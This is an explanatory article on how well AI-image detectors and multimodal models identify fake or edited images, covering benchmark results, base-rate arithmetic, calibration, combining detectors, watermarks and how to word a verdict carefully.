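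Damage from sharing can't explain most of this. PE-518 scored 90.7% on RRDataset, which includes re-sent and re-photographed images, and 91.3% on ITW-SM, a set of 10,000 images from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X.

The choice of fakes seems to matter more. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) took ITW-SM's AI images from accounts that openly and regularly post such work, and removed screenshots, memes and pictures with watermarks or heavy text. The people running those accounts don't need their pictures to pass as evidence. A fake in *WildAIGC-Bench* has often convinced enough viewers for a fact-checker to investigate it, and may be a real photograph with one small change.

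The benchmark's team blames the combination of realism, local edits and degradation but doesn't measure how much each contributes, so we can't tell how well PE-518 would do on the wholly generated images alone.

### Fakes that nearly everyone misses

For 222 of the 600 fakes (37%), at least three quarters of the 24 configurations labelled the image real. For 96 fakes (16% of the 600), at least three quarters of the configurations in each group did. These 96 include edits and invented scenes, such as a nonexistent tower near Taipei 101 and a collage that places a football official at two matches.

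The general-purpose models tend to miss the same pictures. All eight missed the same 89 of the 600 fakes, whereas about two would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

Mistakes overlap much less between groups. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 fakes that every visual detector missed. B-Free caught 79 of the 240 fakes that Gemini missed, close to the 87 expected if the two made their mistakes independently.

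Calling an image fake whenever either Gemini or B-Free does would raise recall from 60% to 73%. The false-positive rate would be at most 4.7%, reached if the two never wrongly flagged the same photograph, so balanced accuracy would be at least 84%, compared with 79% for Gemini alone. This pair looks good partly because both models rarely flag genuine photographs. Only 35 of the 80 possible pairs of a visual detector and a general-purpose model did better than the general-purpose model alone.

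### The vehicles outside the shop

One of the edited images in the collection is a photograph of a storefront that someone submitted to show that a fire hazard had been cleared, according to the Chinese newspaper Dazhong News. The original shows two parked vehicles, which the edit removed. None of the 24 configurations both flagged the edit and accepted the original.

Removing the vehicles is manipulation under any definition that considers meaning, since they were the hazard. But the edited picture shows a plausible, ordinary storefront, no famous event contradicts it, and most of the scene is unchanged. A detector would have to find traces of the repainted area, or an inspector would have to compare the picture with the original.

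The benchmark has 20 such pairs of an edit and its original. In 17 of them, most configurations accepted both pictures. Gemini got both pictures right in eight pairs, Kimi-K3 in seven, DDA in five and PE-518 in none.

The scores behind the verdicts are only a little better. The three best visual detectors on this measure, DDA, DRCT and CO-SPY, each scored the edit higher than its original in 14 of the 20 pairs. A detector that assigned scores at random would do at least that well about 6% of the time, so 20 pairs are too few to show that any of these detectors responds to the edits.

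### How general-purpose models reach a verdict

Each general-purpose model received one image, without source links or reference images, and a request for a verdict with a short reason. The reasons often refer to things that visual detectors aren't designed to use.

Some models detect fakes by the generator's watermark. GPT-5.6-sol rejected a post about a train because the picture carried the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. When the team cropped the watermark out, GPT accepted the picture as plausible news footage.

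In other cases the models check the caption. Two pictures in an Instagram post showed cricketers celebrating together at the 2026 final, and GPT judged it unlikely that these players had appeared together there. Without the caption, it classified the same pictures as real because the lighting and gestures looked natural.

Knowledge of the world can help models detect fakes even without a caption. Kimi classified a picture of a burning Hollywood sign as fake, partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. Gemini detected that a picture of a flooded Disney World didn't match the park's real layout. GPT classified both pictures as real.

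The cropping experiment provides more direct evidence of how a model reached its verdict than the model's own explanation, which isn't proof. On the 126 fakes with both a full and a cropped version, cropping lowered the general-purpose models' average recall by 12.8 percentage points but raised the specialists' by 4.6 points and the visual detectors' by 5.0. The next table groups these images by what the crop removed and leaves out ten unclear cases.

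| What the crop removed | Images | General-purpose models | Visual detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator mark or AI label only | 25 | −23.0 | +3.6 |
| Text describing the claim only | 44 | −10.8 | +5.2 |
| Both | 12 | −44.8 | +5.8 |
| Neither | 35 | +1.1 | +4.6 |

The general-purpose models lost no accuracy when the crop removed neither cue, so the smaller frame wasn't the problem. Only 12 images lost both cues, but the pattern is consistent with the explanations in the models' outputs.

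The parts of a screenshot surrounding a fake image are mostly a distraction for a visual detector. Cropping them out can also enlarge the fake. If it fills a quarter of a post and the detector shrinks the whole post to a fixed size, cropping first gives the fake four times as many pixels. To separate the two effects, the team blurred the surroundings without changing the fake's size. PE-518 detected 13 of the 126 fakes in the full posts, 16 with blurred surroundings and 18 after cropping, so both effects may contribute. AIDE gained 23 points from cropping, while the other nine detectors gained 3 on average.

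### Whether this counts as detecting manipulation

Someone deciding whether to believe a post has good reason to want a model that uses the same evidence as a human fact-checker, such as a watermark or the fact that the Hollywood sign didn't burn. But reading a watermark and checking an image against known events are different abilities from detecting traces of generation in the pixels, and they fail in different ways.

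A watermark is easy to crop out. It is also easy to add, so someone could discredit a genuine photograph by pasting a Sora watermark onto it. A model that relies on the caption may classify a genuine photograph as fake because the caption is false. Knowledge of events helps least with breaking news, when the model has nothing to compare the picture with. It could also lead the model to classify a genuine picture of something unlikely as fake.

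*WildAIGC-Bench* can't measure how often these errors happen. All 638 genuine photographs are plain files with no separate crop, so no model is tested on a real photograph inside a post with a false caption or a misleading mark. A model that classified every sensational post as fake would therefore get a misleadingly high score on the full files.

The scores on cropped images are therefore the fairer measure of detection, and the general-purpose models still lead clearly on them. Cropping lowers their average recall over all 600 fakes only from 54.5% to 51.9%, because most of the files had no surrounding material to remove. It is unknown how much of the remaining lead comes from visible flaws and how much from knowledge of places and events.

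### What the collection leaves out

The benchmark includes only fakes that someone has documented as made or altered by AI. It omits fakes that nobody noticed and those that people suspected but couldn't trace. If the omitted fakes are more skillfully made than the documented ones, recall on all circulating fakes would be lower than these figures. The team also excluded obviously stylized artwork, so the results don't cover AI-generated paintings.

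The images are spread unevenly across sources. The fact-checking site Lead Stories supplied 131 of the 600 fakes, and five news organizations supplied almost 90% of the genuine photographs. When the team gave every web page equal weight, Gemini's balanced accuracy fell from 79.2% to 76.6%, but it still ranked first. Professional press photographs may also be easier to accept as real than compressed phone pictures, so the low false-positive rates may not hold for ordinary users' photographs.

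The general-purpose models may have seen some of the fakes during training. Many of these pictures spread widely, alongside articles explaining that they were fake, so a model could recognize a picture instead of judging it. The team acknowledges this possibility but doesn't measure its effect. One way to measure it would be to compare each model's results on fakes published before and after its training data ends.

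However, the general-purpose models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning and couldn't search the web, so they might do better in practice. The 24 configurations also don't include any of the commercial detection services that NewsGuard tested on war photographs.

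## From a score to a verdict

Gemini-3.8-Flash, the most accurate model on *WildAIGC-Bench*, caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.57% of the genuine photographs. The probability that a flagged picture is fake depends heavily on how common fakes are. A user can't assume it is about 98%, because 1.57% is the share of genuine photographs that the model flags, not the share of flagged pictures that are genuine.

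### When most flags are false alarms

Suppose a website runs 10,000 uploaded images through a detector with those error rates, and 1% of the images are fake. The detector catches 60 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flags about 155 of the 9,900 authentic images, so only 28% of the flagged images are fake. The table compares this with a collection in which half the images are fake.

| | 1% fake | 50% fake |
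|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 60 of 100 | 3,000 of 5,000 |
| Authentic images flagged | 155 of 9,900 | 79 of 5,000 |
| Share of flagged images that are fake | 28% | 97% |
| Share of unflagged images that are fake | 0.4% | 29% |

For a recall $r$, a false-positive rate $f$ and a share of fakes $\pi$, the probability that a flagged image is fake is

$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

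A flag multiplies the odds that an image is fake by $r/f$, here about 38. Odds of 1 to 99 become 38 to 99, which is the 28% probability in the table. With these error rates, most flags are false alarms whenever fewer than about 2.6% of the images are fake.

When fakes are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching extra fakes. Raising recall from 60% to 100% would increase the share of flagged images that are fake from 28% to only 39%, while halving the false-positive rate would increase it to 44%. But small false-positive rates are hard to measure. The 1.57% rate comes from 10 mistakes on 638 photographs, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.9% and 2.9%, and the share of flagged images that are fake between about 17% and 40%.

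Users rarely know how common fakes are, but they can make a rough estimate from how a picture reached them. A fact-checker mostly sees pictures that somebody already doubts, so a picture flagged there is more likely to be fake than one flagged by a platform that scans every upload, since most uploads are ordinary photographs.

### What a score of 0.9 means

A detector is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequencies, so that 90% of the images it scores 0.9 are fake. Training encourages this. Suppose a share $q$ of some similar-looking training images is fake and the network gives them all the score $s$. Their average binary cross-entropy is

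$$-\left[\,q \log s + (1-q)\log(1-s)\,\right],$$

which is lowest when $s = q$. But $q$ describes the training collection, where often half the images are fake.

If a detector is perfectly calibrated on a collection where half the images are fake, a score of 0.9 means the odds that an image is fake are 9 to 1. On an otherwise similar website where 1% of images are fake, the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. Under the same assumptions, Hive's score of 96.9% for the authentic Netanyahu video that NewsGuard examined would correspond to a probability of about 24%.

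Generator shift can also ruin calibration, because a new generator's fakes may get low scores. A developer can correct the scores with a calibrator, a curve fitted to labeled images that converts each score into the share of fakes observed at that score. If the curve always rises, the ranking of the images and the AUC stay the same. But the labeled images have to resemble the ones people will check, and the developer still has to adjust for how common fakes are.

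### Scoring 79% by always answering "fake"

The mix of real and fake images in a test can make its result as misleading as a single score. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on 79 fakes and 21 real images. A program that labels every image "fake" would get 79% of them right.

To avoid rewarding such a program, they ranked the detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the verdicts follow the true labels. It can be written as

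$$\text{MCC} = (r - f)\,\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{p(1-p)}}.$$

As before, $r$ is the recall, $f$ the false-positive rate and $\pi$ the share of fakes, while $p$ is the share of all images that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1, a detector that is always wrong scores −1, and random guessing averages about 0. For the program that always answers "fake", $p$ is 1 and the formula's denominator is zero, so the score is set to 0 by convention.

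The table shows selected results, all at a threshold of 0.5. The multimodal models had no training for the task and received a general prompt asking for a forensic judgment.

| Detector | Type | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy | MCC | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 98.7% | 14.3% | 96% | 0.88 | 97.9% |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 83.5% | 9.5% | 85% | 0.65 | 89.0% |
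| Gemini | Multimodal model | 51.9% | 4.8% | 61% | 0.39 | 70.0% |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 35.4% | 0% | 49% | 0.32 | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Multimodal model | 35.4% | 0% | 49% | 0.32 | 79.1% |
| Hive | Commercial | 30.4% | 0% | 45% | 0.29 | 90.0% |
| dima806 | Open | 100% | 90.5% | 81% | 0.28 | 65.5% |
| Sightengine | Commercial | 25.3% | 0% | 41% | 0.26 | 70.2% |
| DRCT | Open | 35.4% | 9.5% | 47% | 0.23 | 86.6% |
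| GLM-5.2 | Multimodal model | 89.9% | 100% | 71% | −0.15 | 47.0% |

The median MCC was 0.32 for the five commercial services, 0.20 for the seven multimodal models and 0.06 for the 24 open detectors. GLM-5.2 flagged every real image and still reached 71% accuracy.

The open detector dima806 flagged all the fakes and 19 of the 21 real images, 98 of the 100 in total, so its MCC is

$$\left(1 - \frac{19}{21}\right)\sqrt{\frac{0.79 \cdot 0.21}{0.98 \cdot 0.02}} \approx 0.28.$$

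Hive, which caught only 24 fakes but raised no false alarms, has almost the same MCC. The measure shows that neither detector is good at its task, but not that they make opposite mistakes. MCC also depends on the proportion of fakes. With the same error rates, the detector in the worked example would have an MCC of 0.63 if half the images were fake and 0.40 if 1% were. Reporting recall and the false-positive rate separately avoids both problems.

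### Good rankings, poor verdicts

TruthScan, Hive, DRCT and Claude Opus 4.8 all had AUCs above 79%, but each missed about two-thirds of the fakes. TruthScan had the highest AUC of the four, yet most of its scores for fakes were below 0.5. Since it flagged no real images, a lower threshold would probably have caught many more fakes while flagging few real images. Deshmukh and colleagues describe 0.5 as the detectors' default threshold, although Hive recommends 0.9.

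Hive's and Sightengine's recall may also be low because they focus on entirely generated images, while the test includes face swaps, video avatars and photographs edited with Samsung's phone software. Deshmukh and colleagues call the phone edits the hardest to detect, because most of each picture is genuine. That is plausible, but it can't be checked against the paper's results, which aren't broken down by type of fake.

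With only 21 real images, a single false alarm changes the false-positive rate by almost five percentage points. Neural Defend's three false alarms are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 36%. In a collection with 1% fakes, only about 6.5% of its flags would be correct at the measured false-positive rate of 14.3%, and only about a quarter would be correct even at a rate of 3%. If fakes are rare, neither Neural Defend nor Reality Defender looks suitable for use without human review, although the paper names them as the only two detectors that a user could plausibly trust that way.

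The pictures are also unusually small, with 78 of the 100 measuring at most 256 pixels on their longer side. Each detector ran once, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Deshmukh and colleagues accept that the collection is a stress test and can't measure accuracy in ordinary use. The large gap between Neural Defend and most of the other detectors is probably real for images like these, but the ranking in the middle of the table isn't reliable.

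### Why a second detector may add little

Running several detectors can make a verdict more reliable, but how much it helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

Suppose two detectors with the error rates in the worked example both flag an image from the collection with 1% fakes. If their mistakes are independent, each flag multiplies the odds by 38, and the probability that the image is fake rises to about 94%. If the second detector always agrees with the first, its flag adds no information and the probability stays at 28%. Real pairs fall between these two cases because detectors often share training data, encoders or image preparation steps.

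Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Fusion Under Component Failure* that their combined system did not deliver the expected gain. It used three open detectors that produced five scores, three of them from versions of AIDE trained on different images. A small model, trained on a separate collection, combined the five scores into one, a technique called stacking.

On 2,000 portraits, half of them StyleGAN faces, the combined system had an AUC of 99.0%, slightly below the 99.6% of its best single detector. Retraining the combining model on similar portraits put the system ahead of that detector, but only by about 0.25 points. On 80 screenshots, neither the combined system nor any single detector did measurably better than guessing, though a test this small could miss a modest ability.

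Singh and colleagues found another weakness in the portrait results. A program could separate the real portraits from the generated ones using only the JPEG file headers, so some of the detectors may have responded to compression. The study still shows that a rule for combining scores can be as specific to its training data as a detector is, but it doesn't show that combining detectors is useless.

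The scores from the two AIDE versions that the team compared disagreed less than any other pair. All three versions prepare images with the same code, so an image that makes this code fail leaves all three without a score. Singh and colleagues compare this with an old finding in software engineering that programs written independently for the same task still tend to fail on the same inputs. Treating the five scores as independent would therefore greatly overstate the evidence.

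### When a detector gives no answer

A detector can also return no verdict. The classic rule for when it should do so comes from the computer scientist C. K. Chow. If a wrong verdict carries a penalty of 1 and no verdict carries a penalty of $c$, the detector should return a verdict only when its probability of being right is at least $1-c$. With $c = 0.1$, it labels an image fake if the probability that the image is fake is 0.9 or more, labels it authentic if that probability is 0.1 or less, and otherwise returns no verdict. The rule needs calibrated probabilities, because a detector that assigns high probabilities to wrong verdicts will rarely abstain.

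Abstaining also complicates comparisons. A detector that skips difficult images can look more accurate than one that classifies every image, so a fair test reports the share of images each detector classified. In *VendorBench-100*, 34 of the 36 detectors classified every image.

The abstentions that Singh and colleagues studied came instead from software failures. An early version of their system recorded a score of 0 whenever a detector couldn't read an image. Since 0 also means "certainly authentic", every unreadable file counted as a confident vote for authenticity. On some Apple computers, a software fault kept all three AIDE versions from returning a usable number. The system still gave a verdict, without a warning, and one document's score for being fake was 1.00 on one run and 0.02 on another.

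The team then had the system treat failed scores as missing. But the combining model's training data contained no missing scores, so its response to them was arbitrary. When four of the five scores were missing and the fifth indicated a real image, it returned a 99.85% probability that the image was AI-generated. With all five missing, it returned 99.95%.

Singh and colleagues recommend a quorum rule, under which the system gives a verdict only if at least two detectors with different designs have produced a score. The rule prevented both failures without retraining. A rule that accepted any two scores would have been weaker, since two versions of AIDE could have satisfied it.

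### Watermarks and signed records

A classifier infers an image's origin from traces that a generator leaves unintentionally, whereas watermarks and provenance data are added on purpose. An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern that the generator builds into the pixels. Content Credentials, a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, attach a cryptographically signed record of the file's origin to the file. Anyone can check who signed the record and whether it has changed since.

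These signals can be stronger evidence of origin than a detector's score because they identify a particular tool or signer. A signed record from a camera can also support the claim that a photograph is authentic. But neither signal shows whether the picture's caption is true.

The record is easy to lose because it is separate from the pixels, and a screenshot doesn't copy it. A watermark is harder to remove. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes a hoax picture of US senator Mitch McConnell whose SynthID watermark was still detectable after people had screenshotted the picture and shared it on several platforms. This one case doesn't show that a watermark survives every kind of processing, and Singh and colleagues warn that screenshots, crops and re-encoding can remove provenance signals.

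The absence of either signal proves very little. On October 7, 2026, Google opened a public website for checking images for SynthID watermarks. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) reports that the site covers only images from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. When Novak uploaded a picture made with Grok, the site found no watermark and warned that a company outside the program might have generated the image.

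Suppose half the pictures in a collection are fake, 30% of the fakes carry a watermark, and the checker finds every watermark. A picture without a watermark is still 41% likely to be fake, down from 50% before the check.

A positive result isn't infallible either, because a watermark checker also needs a threshold. In a simplified example with a 20-bit watermark, an unmarked photograph would match each bit only by chance. If the checker requires all 20 bits to match, about one unmarked photograph in a million will pass. If it allows up to three wrong bits, so that it still works on compressed copies, about one in 780 will. SynthID's design is different, but any checker that tolerates damage involves some version of this trade-off.

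### Mistakes by Google's checker

In an investigation published on October 21, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found five images shared by politicians that Google's SynthID checker labelled as "made or edited" with AI. The people who had posted them said the images were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

The five images appear to be real, but a politician's denial doesn't prove it, because an assistant or a phone app may have used AI to brighten a picture without the politician knowing. Five cases also don't give a false-positive rate, which would require knowing how many authentic images people had checked. They do show that a journalist shouldn't treat a positive watermark result as conclusive when other evidence contradicts it.

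People had earlier run into errors when they checked for SynthID through Google's chatbot, Gemini. The Intercept (2026) got contradictory answers about one doctored picture that the White House had posted. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that when a user asked about later files in a chat, Gemini could repeat its result for the first one. Google said on July 16 that it had fixed this problem.

Gemini may also add false details to a correct result. Novak used it to generate a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with a McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly identified the picture as AI-generated or edited, but added that the mascot had been inserted into a real photograph from March 2024. Novak could not find such a photograph. A watermark can show that a company's tool processed an image, but not what the image looked like before.

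Even a correct finding of "made or edited" doesn't establish whether the edit matters. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* concerns a photograph from a Scottish National Party press event. The party said it had edited the picture to make a sunlit billboard clearer and that the people in it were "100% real". Agency photographs show a very similar scene with a darker billboard. A verdict of "fake" would have suggested that the event never happened.

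### What a careful verdict contains

A verdict should therefore name the kind of manipulation the detector can find. "No sign that a model generated the whole picture" is a useful result, but it doesn't rule out a small repair, especially if the editor restored the original background.

A score such as "97% AI" doesn't include the detector's error rates or describe the images they were measured on. The verdict should therefore include the detector's recall and false-positive rate at the threshold used, measured on images similar to the one in question. Results on original files from a generator aren't enough to judge a compressed press photograph. If nobody has tested the detector on similar images, the verdict should state that its error rates for such images are unknown.

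The rest of the verdict should describe the other evidence, which often decides the verdict. Full Fact's *AI picture of Saudi tower attack circulates online* (2026) cites a positive result from OpenAI's detector and also reports that the picture didn't match official images of recent attacks. That mismatch would still count against the picture if the detector were wrong.

Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* examined a picture that carried a SynthID watermark. The picture had been online since at least February, and the march took place on May 16, so the claim that it showed the march was false whether or not AI had made the picture.

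If a fact-checker uses the detector from the worked example on a picture of a damaged building, a careful verdict might read: "The detector, which looks for AI generation or editing, flagged this picture. In a test on news images, it caught 60% of fakes and wrongly flagged about 1.6% of genuine photographs. Two agency photographs from the same day show the building undamaged." If the detector hadn't flagged the picture, the fact-checker should write that it found no sign of AI but missed 40% of fakes in the test, and shouldn't call the picture authentic on that basis.
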